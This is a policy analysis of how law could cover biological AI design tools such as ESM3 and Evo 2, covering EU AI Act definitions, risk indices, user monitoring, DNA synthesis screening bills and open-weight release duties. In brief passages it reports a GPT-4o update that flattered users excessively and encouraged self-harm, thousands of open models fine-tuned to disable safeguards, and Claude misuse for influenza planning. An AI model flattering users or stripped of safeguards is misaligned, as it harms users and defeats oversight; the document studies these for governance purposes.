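Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, test ESM3 against each of the Act's criteria. They want the Act to cover ESM3 because they judge that it could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. They call this judgement subjective and do not support it with measurements. They conclude, however, that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

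**Generality.** A general-purpose model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and fit into many downstream systems. ESM3 meets the last condition, since other software and laboratory pipelines can use its output. It is harder to say whether ESM3 is general, because the Act never defines the word. One recital suggests that a model counts as general if it has at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data by predicting hidden parts of it. Even the small ESM3 meets that test. The next recital gives models that produce text, audio, images or video as typical examples, which counts against ESM3. ESM3 can generate sequences, predict structures, find a sequence to fit a structure and label a protein's functions. A court could call these distinct tasks or treat them as a single task, protein design.

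The language requirement in the Commission's guidelines is a bigger obstacle. The Commission explains that models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives them such a wide range of abilities. It lists models of chess, weather and physical systems as outside the definition. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 fails this test because it never takes in or produces human language. That slightly overstates the point, since Hayes and colleagues built ESM3's function keywords from written descriptions of proteins, but the conclusion holds because ESM3 still can't write sentences.

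Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP as the compute of the smallest ESM3, but its developers give that figure for the largest. The difference matters because the analysis focuses on the small version, which is the easiest for a malicious user to copy. Neither version is near the 10^25 threshold. The large version exceeds the 10^23 FLOP that the guidelines expect of a general-purpose model, but the small one very probably doesn't, so it very probably fails on compute as well as on language.

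Annex XIII's designation criteria name biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs, so the legislators evidently had biology in mind. However, the Commission can designate only a model that is already general-purpose. If the guidelines are right, the Commission could designate a chatbot that also reads DNA but not a model trained only on DNA.

Another obstacle, which the paper discusses less, is that a designated model must match the most advanced models in capabilities or impact. Qureshi and colleagues rely on ESM3 being at the frontier of protein design, so their argument works only if the Commission accepts a comparison within a single field.

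They propose four remedies. The Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 now. It could also revise its guidelines on its own, either by dropping the language requirement or by adding a test for models that do many things within one field. The legislature could amend Article 51 to allow designation of any model that meets the annex's criteria, even if it is not general-purpose. Outside the Act, the EU could write duties into its proposed Biotech Act or add biological model weights to its list of dual-use exports, though export controls would not address misuse inside the EU.

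Qureshi and colleagues prefer designation combined with new guidelines, because amending the Act would take a long time. But an amendment would fit the problem best, because the Act classifies models by how general they are, while the worry about ESM3 concerns a specialised ability. The other routes within the Act require stretching "general-purpose" to cover a model that works only with proteins.

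### Is protein sequence a language?

Hopkins (2025) thinks the Commission could bring these models under the law by clarifying its guidelines (*Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*). Like Halstead, she distinguishes the risks of these models from those of chatbots. She worries mainly that the biological models might make any single attack far worse.

Hopkins offers two readings of the guidelines under which the large ESM3 could count as a general-purpose model. The first is that the guidelines refer to "language" without specifying human language, and ESM3 processes and generates proteins as strings of amino acids whose order carries meaning. The second is that the guidelines allow that a model may "exceptionally" be general-purpose without meeting the usual criterion. Hopkins argues that ESM3 stores knowledge, reasons across sequence, structure and function, and communicates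 in the language of proteins, the three abilities the Commission values in language models. She adds that the output of one narrow biological tool often serves as the input of another, so several together can do more than any one alone.

The wording of the guidelines supports the narrow reading of "language". They follow "generate language" with a reference to text or audio, and the Commission's explanation mentions speech. If any meaningful string of symbols were language, a model that writes out chess moves would qualify too, yet the Commission excludes models trained to play chess. The word "exceptionally" also suits an unusual individual model better than a whole field. Because large fines depend on the definition, a provider could fairly object if it learned only afterwards that amino acid sequences counted as language.

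One objection to a broad reading is that even harmless open-source models would need the copyright policy and the training summary. This objection is weak against Hopkins's first reading, which keeps the 10^23 threshold and would bring in only a handful of models. It is stronger against the second, which has no minimum compute and could reach many university laboratories.

Hopkins replies that only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties, and that the Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. She considers ESM3's large version too commercial for that exemption. Evo 2 is a harder case, because a research institute developed it and released everything openly. If it counts as pure research, the Act would not cover one of the largest open biological models, however the Commission settles the argument about language.

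The narrow reading seems to fit the current guidelines better. The Act itself leaves more room for a broad reading, and *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, took the EU's rules for generative AI to include biological design tools. Hopkins's second reading is the more plausible of her two, but a developer could not safely assume it was right or wrong until the Commission revised the text.

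### How many tools are dangerous, and how many are open?

The best attempt to sort dangerous tools from harmless ones is the Global Risk Index, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe published in 2025. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, summarises the index's three criteria as maturity, availability and capabilities relevant to misuse. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 of the 57 state-of-the-art tools examined were "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 were "Amber", meaning they should be followed up case by case.

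*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary on that year's International AI Safety Report, states that 8 of the 13 high-risk tools (61.5%) are fully open-source. The tools in the index were chosen because they were advanced, so the 23% rated Red is weak evidence about the hundreds of smaller ones. The ratings also concern what a tool could contribute to misuse, not actual misuse.

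Epoch AI's 2026 survey covers far more tools in less depth. Epoch searched academic databases for models released since September 2024, used language models to screen about 34,000 papers, and ended up with a database of 1,196 models. It manually checked every entry that reported a safeguard. Only 3.2% of the models had one, or 1.4% excluding frontier chatbots. About 2.5% had a documented risk assessment. An earlier Epoch count of more than 360 models also found safeguards in fewer than 3%.

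A missing safeguard isn't evidence that a tool is dangerous. Nearly half of the database consists of tools for engineering proteins or designing small molecules such as drugs, and many of these would need no safeguards. The comparison with frontier chatbots is more informative, because 95% of those in the survey had safeguards, although Epoch did not assess how well any of them worked. Chatbot developers are companies that expect scrutiny, whereas most biological models come from universities.

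The survey also suggests that biological tools are less open than is commonly claimed. Only 23% of the models had public weights, though 58% had public code for running them and 46% had public training data. Halstead's statement that users can download the vast majority referred to cutting-edge tools, which may be more open than the average. Withholding a small model's weights offers less protection when its code and data are public, because someone could retrain it cheaply. Companies keep many of their tools private. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), which reports on a RAND study, describes the open tools and data from universities and research institutes as the greater concern, and warns that restricting them could slow science.

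In 2025, researchers used Evo models, which are among the most advanced biological models, to design whole genomes of bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025) reports 16 new viruses, several of them more infectious than the natural viruses they were modelled on. The result is evidence that AI can design a complete, working virus, but only indirect evidence about human disease, because these viruses don't infect people.

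When Pannu and colleagues listed examples of other dangerous abilities for each category of risky biological research, these were still mostly hypothetical, and researchers had fully realised and validated only one. Pannu and colleagues also knew of no published third-party biosecurity assessment of any model trained on biological sequences. In a spring 2026 survey of the field, NTI described progress in biological tools as steady and incremental.

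### The laboratory bottleneck

A biological design can't harm anyone until someone makes it, and making it takes skill. According to Qureshi and colleagues, Peppin and colleagues argued in 2025 that today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. Qureshi and colleagues reply that an attack involves a series of steps, and that making several of them easier raises the chance of completing them all.

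A made-up example shows why both can be right. If a group has an even chance at each of seven steps, its chance of completing them all is 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. If tools raise the chance to 75% at four of the steps, the total becomes 0.75^4 × 0.5^3, or about 4%, roughly five times as high. Now suppose the group lacks laboratory skill, so that one of the remaining steps has a chance of one in a thousand. The tools still multiply the total by five, but only from about 0.0016% to 0.008%. How much design tools matter therefore depends mostly on how hard the laboratory work is for the people using them.

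The laboratory work still seems very hard for novices. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which novices with access to chatbots were not significantly more likely to complete a set of laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. This supports the idea of a laboratory bottleneck, but the trial did not measure what design tools add. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute the bottleneck and argue that chatbots can already guide motivated users. The Belfer Center at Harvard considers laboratories, trained staff and experimental testing to be real barriers that are getting weaker.

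The argument is much weaker for experts, because they already have the skill, and Moulange and colleagues expected misuse to come from them first. But a duty on new public tools would restrain a state weapons programme least, because it could train its own models or use existing open ones. The duty could most affect competent scientists without a state behind them, and nobody knows how many of them would ever consider an attack.

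AI agents could widen that group. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, published *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), which describes agents that can already select and run several biological tools. This may reduce the expertise a user needs. Halstead's 2024 view that such systems were too immature to empower a novice now looks dated, though no trial has yet tested novices with agents and design tools together.

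The law can also reach design tools indirectly, through agents. When signatories of the EU's Code of Practice assess a capable agent, the software they have to consider could include ESM3 or Evo 2, even though neither tool's developer has any duties itself. The provider of a hosted agent could then refuse to run certain tools for certain purposes. But a user who combined an open design tool with an open-weight chatbot trained below 10^25 FLOP would face no such refusal, and the law would not require either developer to assess the combination.

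### Triggers that would fit biological tools

On this evidence, duties would be hard to justify for every biological model but seem reasonable for the few that resemble the index's Red tools. The difficulty is identifying those few before release.

A law could define its trigger by function. American policy on risky biological research already describes experiments by what they would do, such as changing which species an agent can infect. Moulange and colleagues suggest using that policy as a model for defining a "biological design tool of concern". Pannu and colleagues also prefer tests of capability to lists of dangerous pathogens. A list gives a clear line, but it misses new threats and may create false confidence. Pannu and colleagues would start with capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic, so that most biological models would carry no legal duties.

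Function has to mean what a model can do rather than what its developer built it for, because models can be adapted to new tasks. Researchers made AlphaMissense, for instance, by adapting AlphaFold2, which Google DeepMind had developed for a different task. Applying this definition requires testing, but Pannu and colleagues found no agreed method for testing biological models. A legislature could define the function in a statute, but a regulator would have to develop the tests.

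Training data is easier to check because a developer knows what data it will use before training starts. Data also seems to limit these models more than compute does. NTI proposes that policymakers consider the kind and amount of data as well as compute. The rule would need careful drafting, because about 2% of the entries in UniProtKB, a standard protein database, come from viruses, and a duty triggered by any viral data would cover a huge number of ordinary models. A narrower trigger could cover far fewer. In Epoch's survey, 38 of the 1,009 models with known training data used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, though some of those surely serve vaccine research or surveillance.

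The trigger should be based on the amount of sensitive data, because using its share of the total would repeat the mistake in the word "primarily". It should also apply to fine-tuning, since about one in five models in the survey started from an existing model, most often one from the open ESM-2 family. Someone who adds sensitive data to a harmless public model would then cross the threshold, and the original developer would not.

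A regulator could also **designate** particular tools by name. This is the most precise method, and the Global Risk Index shows that experts can produce a short list. But the index does not disclose which tools it assessed, presumably because a list of the most dangerous tools would also help people who want to find them. A regulator could notify a developer in confidence, but the designation would be hard to keep secret if the tool then disappeared from its download page. Designation also tends to come late, and a regulator that rates a tool Red after its release can influence only the next version.

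RAND's planned successor to the index would shorten the delay. It is meant to search for new tools almost as they appear, pass the worrying ones to experts, and share the detailed assessments only with trusted governments. But a tool with public weights could still spread before the experts finished assessing it.

The most workable trigger probably combines these methods. A developer that used more than a set amount of listed data would have to notify a regulator and complete a short assessment before release. Heavier duties would apply only if the model then showed a listed function, and the regulator could designate a tool that the data rule didn't cover. Compute would play little part, since the training compute of RoseTTAFold and Evo 2 differs by a factor of about 6,000 and no single threshold suits both.

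Universities would do most of this paperwork, so the first stage would have to be quick. RAND is developing an online calculator that gives developers a rough risk rating based on a model's characteristics and their release plans. RAND does not intend the rating to certify that a model is safe, so a regulator that adopted something similar would still need its own staff to check the answers.

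## What would a duty to monitor a biological design tool involve?

Proposals to monitor biological AI can refer to three separate activities. A developer can watch how people use its tool, a government body can track which tools exist and what they can do, and sellers of made-to-order DNA can check what customers order, which is known as synthesis screening. These activities place duties on different people and produce different records, so a statute that simply required "monitoring" would leave regulators to decide most of what the duty involves.

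Suppose a small university laboratory has built a protein design tool. Scientists can enter their requirements on the laboratory's website and get designs back, and the site runs 20,000 of these jobs a month. Scientists can also download the weights and run the tool on their own computers.

### A developer watching its users

No threshold in force seems to cover design tools, so the laboratory currently has no duty to monitor its users. Sherwood Randall's *Deterrence by Resilience*, a plan that Harvard's Belfer Center published in August 2026, would require developers of high-risk AI systems to run biosecurity tests before release, monitor for misuse afterwards and report incidents. The plan would apply to models and automated laboratories that exceed "defined compute and biological capability thresholds". If a tool had to exceed both thresholds, nearly every design tool would be exempt,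 because they use so little compute. If exceeding either were enough, the laboratory's tool could be covered once there was an agreed way to test it.

On the website, the laboratory could record who made each request, what they asked for, what the tool returned and when. It would often need to read these records together, because a filter that judges each request separately might miss a project spread over weeks. Okaz's *أمريكا تتحرك لمنع نماذج الـ«AI» من المساعدة في تطوير أسلحة نووية وبيولوجية*, relaying Reuters, describes such a project on a hosted chatbot. Anthropic found five cases in which researchers had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and one of them had used Claude for weeks to help plan influenza experiments. Anthropic banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards.

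A law would also have to define what the developer must report. In the July U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, a critical safety incident involves unauthorised access to a model's weights, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer. A user's suspicious requests would not count until they led to harm. A useful rule for design tools would have to require reports earlier, perhaps after repeated attempts to design something with a listed dangerous function, and direct them to an office with biologists on its staff.

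For an academic laboratory, the main burden would be staff time. Suppose its tool runs 20,000 harmless jobs a month and its filter wrongly flags 0.5% of them, or 100. At half an hour each, checking them takes 50 hours, or nearly a third of a full-time job. If the filter also catches two worrying jobs that month, and there were no others, fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. A large company can hire a team for this, but a research group would probably give the work to a doctoral student or close the website. The easiest way to comply would be to close the website and leave the tool available for download, which would end the monitoring.

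The records would also contain unpublished research. A user may be designing a drug that a company hopes to patent, and the laboratory running the website may be a scientific competitor. Software could check every job and show a reviewer only the flagged ones, and the laboratory could delete the rest after a fixed period. That period can't be very short if the aim is to notice projects that last for weeks. Mistakes would also harm users, because vaccine research can involve the same experiment as a weapons project. Anthropic did not name the institutions or countries in its five cases, which protected the researchers but left outsiders unable to judge whether the bans were justified.

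### A government body watching the tools

The second kind of monitoring records facts about tools instead of users. A register might list each tool's developer, version, capabilities and training data, and whether its weights are public. The government could compile much of this from scientific papers without placing a duty on anyone, as RAND plans to do with its automated search for new tools. The government would have to require developers to report unpublished tools and private test results.

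For the laboratory, this would mean a form for each release and perhaps for each major update. That is far less work than reviewing flagged jobs every month, and users would lose no privacy. The regulator would have more to do. If it spent one working day on each of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's survey, it would need about five and a half staff-years, not counting retests of tools that had changed. It would need a quick first check, based for example on training data, to choose which tools to examine properly.

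A detailed assessment of a dangerous tool could help someone misuse it, so the register could be public while the assessments stayed within government. A developer would still need to see the assessment of its own tool to correct mistakes and add the right safeguards.

The United States has no obvious agency for this work. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) argue in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* that the country lacks clear, accountable oversight of biological risks in general. NTI (2025) proposes an agile, independent biosecurity agency that would coordinate with CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. Sherwood Randall would instead give a body such as CAISI the power to set standards for testing and risk assessment. CAISI already tests AI models, but a biosecurity agency could consider tools, laboratories and DNA orders together. That suits design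 tools better because a design is harmless until someone makes it.

The main frontier bills would do little to fill the gap. The July text of the FRONTIER Act covers only general-purpose models above 10^26 operations and defines no separate category for biological tools, so the university laboratory would have no duties under it.

Whether the MONITOR and SAFE AI bills would cover design tools depends on what counts as an advanced model. A definition based on general ability or very large training runs would exclude the laboratory's tool, while one based on dangerous biological capability could include it.

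Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced another bill, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers of covered foundation models would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to each model before release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could deploy the model.

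The Department of Commerce would write the rules for covered models. Because "foundation model" usually means a general-purpose model, the bill seems more likely to cover a chatbot that can operate design tools than the tools themselves. It provides for an inspection before release, repeated after substantial changes, instead of continuous monitoring. That timing is right for open weights. But the agency would have at most 60 days, so it would need biological tests ready in advance, and nobody has agreed on any for design tools.

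Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. The clearance argument is stronger for biology than for most subjects, because publishing the tests or the results could be dangerous. Senate negotiators have considered a similar arrangement. Okaz reports that lawmakers want scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could help someone design nuclear or biological weapons.

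### Sellers watching orders

Most laboratories buy DNA from specialised companies, which build it to match a sequence the customer sends. Screening an order means comparing the sequence with a list of dangerous ones and checking the customer's identity and whether they have a legitimate reason for the purchase.

American rules on gene synthesis screening have depended largely on who pays for the research. A federal framework from 2024 covers federally funded buyers. President Trump's executive order of May 2025 directed the White House science office to add enforcement to the framework and called for a strategy to extend screening to research without federal money, as *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the think tank AEI, explains. AEI supports universal screening because a privately funded group could otherwise buy from a company that does no checks.

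The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would close this gap by placing the duty on sellers. U.S. Senators Tom Cotton (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) introduced the bill in January 2026. It covers anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, as well as makers and resellers of synthesis machines, including benchtop models that laboratories use themselves. It places no duty on the developers of design tools.

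Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to issue rules with these main parts:

- Sellers screen orders against a government list of "sequences of concern", and verify each customer's identity and legitimacy.
- Their systems can send information about potentially dangerous orders to a shared mechanism, so that it can detect a customer who has divided an order among several companies.
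- Auditors check the sellers, and testers place trial orders or use similar methods at random intervals to see whether the screening works.
- Anyone who receives federal funds buys only from sellers that comply.

The bill would replace the existing voluntary federal guidelines. The Attorney General could sue a seller that broke the screening rules for up to $750,000, or $500,000 if the seller was an individual. These damages do not apply to the rule for federally funded buyers, so a university that used the wrong supplier would more likely face trouble over its grant. (The clause on damages also refers to a grace period in a subparagraph that does not exist, presumably a drafting slip.)

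Sellers' reporting duties would be surprisingly narrow. They would send information about potentially dangerous orders to the shared mechanism, which the Secretary or a designated independent organisation would run. The bill does not require sellers to tell the police about a suspicious customer, and it sets no period for keeping records. The Secretary might address some of these omissions by regulation, but a seller that simply refused an order might not have to tell anyone why.

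The burden on universities would probably be light. Sellers could offer faster review to institutions with a good record, and the Secretary would have to exempt clearly harmless sequences from customer checks. Screening may still raise prices or delay an unusual order. However, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), which supports the bill, says that many leading American biotechnology firms already follow such standards. If so, the bill would mostly affect the firms that don't, which might otherwise sell to customers refused elsewhere.

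Sellers already know what their own customers order, but pooling orders from many companies creates a new privacy risk because the data could reveal what a competitor was working on. The bill therefore requires "privacy-preserving" submission, without specifying a technique, and exempts customer information from public records requests. Sellers could, for example, send coded summaries that the mechanism can compare without decoding them. Investigators would presumably need a way to identify the customer after a match, and the rules would have to state who may do so and on what evidence.

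### Designs unlike anything on the list

Screening software usually compares an ordered sequence with known dangerous ones and flags close matches. This is sensible for natural sequences, because closely related sequences often have similar functions. Design tools weaken that link between similarity and function by producing new sequences for a chosen function. ESM3's glowing protein is a harmless example. A seller that looked only for close matches could miss a new design with a dangerous function.

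The obvious remedy is to check what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. Sherwood Randall wants mandatory screening to use function-based criteria. The Senate bill is more cautious. It would have the standards agency NIST develop guidelines for deciding whether a novel sequence belongs on the list, and study models that predict function from sequence. The Secretary would have to update the rules at least every two years and could add sequences provisionally in the meantime.

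Predicting what a sequence does is harder than comparing it with known sequences, and the predictions will sometimes be wrong. Strict screening would delay many harmless orders, and loosening it would let some dangerous ones through. The bill offers sellers technical help with ambiguous results, which they would need more often under function-based screening. Prediction errors also make customer checks more important, because those checks work equally well for new and familiar sequences. However, they cannot stop someone with a genuine university post and bad intentions.

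### The same tool on a website and as a download

In a hypothetical case where all three kinds of monitoring are in force, two scientists use the laboratory's tool to design similar proteins, one on the website and the other with the downloaded weights.

| What there is to observe | User of the website | User of the download |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the designer | The laboratory knows it, if it requires accounts | The laboratory knows at most who took the file |
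| Requests and designs | The laboratory can log them | The laboratory sees nothing |
| Repeated attempts over several weeks | The laboratory can connect them | The laboratory sees nothing |
| The tool's abilities | A government body can test them | It can test the released version, but not private modifications |
| An order for DNA | The seller sees the sequence and the customer | The seller sees the sequence and the customer |
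| The purpose of an unfamiliar design | The request may reveal it | The seller has to infer it from the sequence |

Once people download the tool, the laboratory can no longer learn how they use it. The government's knowledge of the tool stays accurate until someone alters a copy. Downloading affects synthesis screening least, because the seller doesn't need to know which tool produced a sequence, or whether a tool was involved. Screening also doesn't require the developer's cooperation.

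The last row shows that a download also deprives the laboratory of information about a design's purpose. Website users have to tell the tool what they want their protein to do, so the laboratory can learn the purpose even when the sequence resembles nothing on a list. After a download, the remaining check is the seller's, which is the most likely to miss new designs because the seller has only the sequence. The Senate bill does not connect a developer's logs with a seller's records, even for hosted tools.

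Two things could change the comparison. If the second scientist uses a hosted chatbot to operate the downloaded tool, the chatbot's provider may see many of the requests, as Anthropic did in its five cases. And if either scientist has a benchtop synthesis machine, there may be no DNA order to screen. Sherwood Randall would require sellers of these machines to know their customers, and the machines to block sequences of concern. A built-in list of these sequences needs regular updates and has the same difficulty with unfamiliar designs.

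### Vetted access to tools

Vetted access requires users to show who they are, where they work and what they need before they can use a tool. The laboratory would check users once instead of trying to work out their intentions from thousands of jobs. It could require vetting only for its most capable version and let anyone download a weaker one.

A laboratory's control over approved users depends on whether it gives them accounts or copies of the model's weights. It can close an account, but it has to trust each institution that receives the weights to protect them for as long as the tool remains dangerous. If 200 institutions receive the weights and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Real institutions might be much more careful, but over enough years the weights of a popular tool could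 still become public.

Vetting also burdens some scientists more than others. Researchers at well-known universities would get through easily, while those at start-ups, in poorer countries or between jobs might wait weeks or give up. An outside body could issue one approval that worked for many tools, so that each laboratory didn't have to investigate its own users. It could draw on the records of legitimacy that the Senate bill would let DNA sellers use for their faster review. A shared approval would be cheaper, but a mistaken refusal would shut a scientist out of every tool that relied on it.

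Hosting the tool causes more problems for confidential work than vetting users does. A company may refuse to send a valuable drug target to another institution's server, and a hospital may be unable to send its data, so both have good reasons to want to download the tool. A developer could let them run it on their own secure servers with software that reports only flagged jobs, but anyone who controls the server might be able to turn the reporting off.

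### Controls on training data

Data controls apply before a tool exists. If developers can't get the data that would give a model a dangerous function, the model is less likely to have that function, and publishing its weights does less harm. The duty would fall mainly on whoever holds the data. A database's operator would check applicants, record who received which files and why, and perhaps forbid recipients to share the files.

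Sherwood Randall proposes a federal office for biological data, stronger access controls on high-risk datasets, and more openness from AI developers about the biological data they use. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) also treats the data itself as something to protect. The openness requirement would also make the government register more useful, because a regulator could look first at tools trained on sensitive data.

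These controls are most promising for unpublished data. Sequences already in public databases, like released weights, are hard to restrict because people have copies. Access controls would also slow some work on vaccines and disease surveillance, so the restricted category would have to be small. Someone could still fine-tune a downloaded model on sensitive data, so the database's operators need to check people who fine-tune models as well as those who build them from scratch.

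In September 2026, OpenAI endorsed three bills on biological data: the Scale Biology Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the Web of Biological Data Act. *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*, in The Straits Times, reports that the company believes the bills will help keep AI from accelerating the threat of biological weapons. But the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, presents the Web of Biological Data Act mainly as a way to promote American innovation. Its article *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* quotes a biomanufacturing trade group that wants high-quality datasets so that AI can design better organisms.

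Both descriptions may be fair. Keeping data in a common format and a known place makes it easier to protect and could support defensive research. It also improves design tools, including those that universities publish for anyone to download. Whether the bills reduce the risk depends on the rules for who may use the most sensitive data. OpenAI's endorsement is not evidence that those rules would be strict.

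## Which duties can a developer still perform after the weights are public?

A developer can perform nearly every duty that falls due before it releases a model's weights. After release, it can still gather information and report it, though less completely than if it hosted the model. It cannot change or shut down copies that other people hold.

| When due | Duty | Can an open-weight developer perform it? | Why |
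|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Test the model | In full | It has the weights and can also test modified versions |
| Before release | Publish a risk plan | In full, if the plan doesn't rely on later control | It can write the plan for an open release |
| Before release | Secure the weights | In full, until release | Afterwards there is nothing left to steal |
| Before release | Decide whether to release | In full, but only once | It cannot reverse the decision |
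| At release | Provide documentation | In full | This takes only information that it has |
| At release | Set licence terms | In part | It can write the terms but rarely sees a breach |
| At release | Stage access | In full, until the last stage | It keeps control while it hosts the model |
| After release | Monitor use | In part | It sees public modified versions but not private use |
| After release | Report incidents | In part | Someone has to tell it about them first |
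| After release | Patch the model | In part | It can publish a corrected version, but users need not switch |
| After release | Suspend the model | Not at all for copies | It can close only its own service and download page |
| After release | Recall the model | Not at all for copies | It cannot find or delete them |

### Before release

An open-weight developer has to test more than the model it plans to publish. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to consider the full range of versions that other people could make from the weights. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.ai, which develops the open-weight GLM models.

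A mistaken test result is also more serious for an open-weight model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A company that wrongly clears a hosted model can add a filter the next day, but an open-weight developer relying on the same imperfect tests cannot add one to copies that others have already downloaded.

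A developer can still write and publish a risk plan, but a plan copied from a hosted model would stop working once the weights were public. Tse and colleagues adapted their plan from an earlier framework that handled moderate risks by checking users' identities, restricting the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people deployed it. These measures all require control of the service through which people reach the model. A developer that promised them and then published the weights would break its own plan, and some laws require large developers to follow their plans.

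Securing the weights matters until they are released, because a thief could otherwise publish the model before testing is finished. The decision to release them is final. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from one platform alone.

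### At release

Documentation is the easiest duty to fulfill for an open model, and outsiders can check it against the weights. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers provide detailed reports and evaluation data. A developer would have to share some of the biology results with a regulator only.

A developer can choose its licence terms, but they may not stay attached to the model. According to Tse and colleagues, people who modify a model and upload the result to a platform do not reliably carry over the original use restrictions. Later users may therefore never see the terms, whether or not anyone could enforce them.

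A developer can delay losing control of a model by releasing it in stages. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing the model's potential for misuse. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then a wider group got hosted access. Z.ai published the weights only after it had completed its safety evaluations. Until then, it could still fix problems that early users found, and the fixes would reach everyone.

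But the early stages will miss some problems if users can only send requests to the model. Casper and colleagues describe an intermediate stage in which users fine-tune the model on the developer's own servers. The developer would leave the users' training data mostly unrestricted so that it could observe realistic misuse before publishing the weights.

Other intermediate stages are less practical. A developer could keep part of the model on its servers, but constant data exchange between the two parts would slow the model down, and nobody knows how well the hidden part would resist reconstruction. It could also encrypt the model so that users need its help with every request. Casper and colleagues report that existing methods handle models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than the 100 billion in a large model. Neither arrangement counts as an open-weight release,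 because users cannot run the whole model on their own.

### After release

A developer that has published its weights can still monitor the model indirectly. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for patterns of abuse on comparable hosted models, checking the modified versions that people share in public, and joining shared warning systems. There are many models to check. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the platform Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models of all kinds by 2025.

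Software can help identify which original model a modified one came from. Some methods compare the weights of two models, and others look for a mark that the developer placed in the weights before release. A determined person can defeat these methods, according to Tse and colleagues, but the methods still make anonymous misuse harder. They show where a model came from but not what its user is doing with it.

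Whether a developer can meet a duty to report incidents depends on when the deadline starts. A developer can easily report within 72 hours of learning about an incident, but it may be unable to report within 72 hours of the incident itself because it may not hear of it for months.

A patch to an open-weight model protects only against misuse by people who choose to install it, though it can also fix errors that users want fixed. If a developer finds that its model gives dangerous medical advice and releases a corrected version, a hospital will probably install it. Someone who wants a model with weak safeguards has no reason to switch, so even if 95% of users did, the remaining 5% could include everyone the patch was meant to stop.

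An order to suspend or recall the model would likewise affect mainly casual users, who would find the model harder to get once the developer closed its download page and asked platforms to remove copies.

### What the developer knows and what it controls

After release, the developer can no longer control copies of the model or see most of how they are used. It still has the weights, so it can keep testing what the model can do, and it may learn more about that than it would have from a closed model. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier.

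Suppose a researcher discovers, eight months after release, that an open-weight model has a dangerous biological skill. The developer can repeat the test, work out which versions are affected and tell a regulator within days, but it can't remove the skill from copies people already have. Cloud companies can still refuse to host the model for certain uses, and DNA sellers can look more closely at certain orders. They can act sooner if the developer has to share what it knows with them.

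An open-weight developer can fully perform a duty to retest a model after release and report the results. Retesting would cost money for as long as the duty lasted, so a law would need to set an end date, perhaps when newer models had made the old one irrelevant.

### The impossibility argument

Some people conclude from the lost control that threshold laws cannot work for open weights unless they ban them. The argument goes like this:

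1. The law requires the developer to keep acting on the model, for instance by cutting off dangerous users or shutting the model down.
2. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot act on other people's copies.
3. Nobody can perform an impossible duty, so the duty either ends at release or in effect forbids release.

Few duties now in force require the developer to keep acting on the model. American state laws mostly require it to publish documents, follow its own plan and report incidents. The main exception is the EU's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk, which the Commission applies throughout a model's life. Even so, a developer might satisfy the duty to mitigate by warning users, publishing a corrected version or helping cloud companies detect misuse. Proposals such as California's recommendations and the AI Kill Switch Act use the term "shut down", which does not allow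 these alternatives. The argument that such duties cannot bind open-weight models is therefore stronger against some proposed laws than against those already passed.

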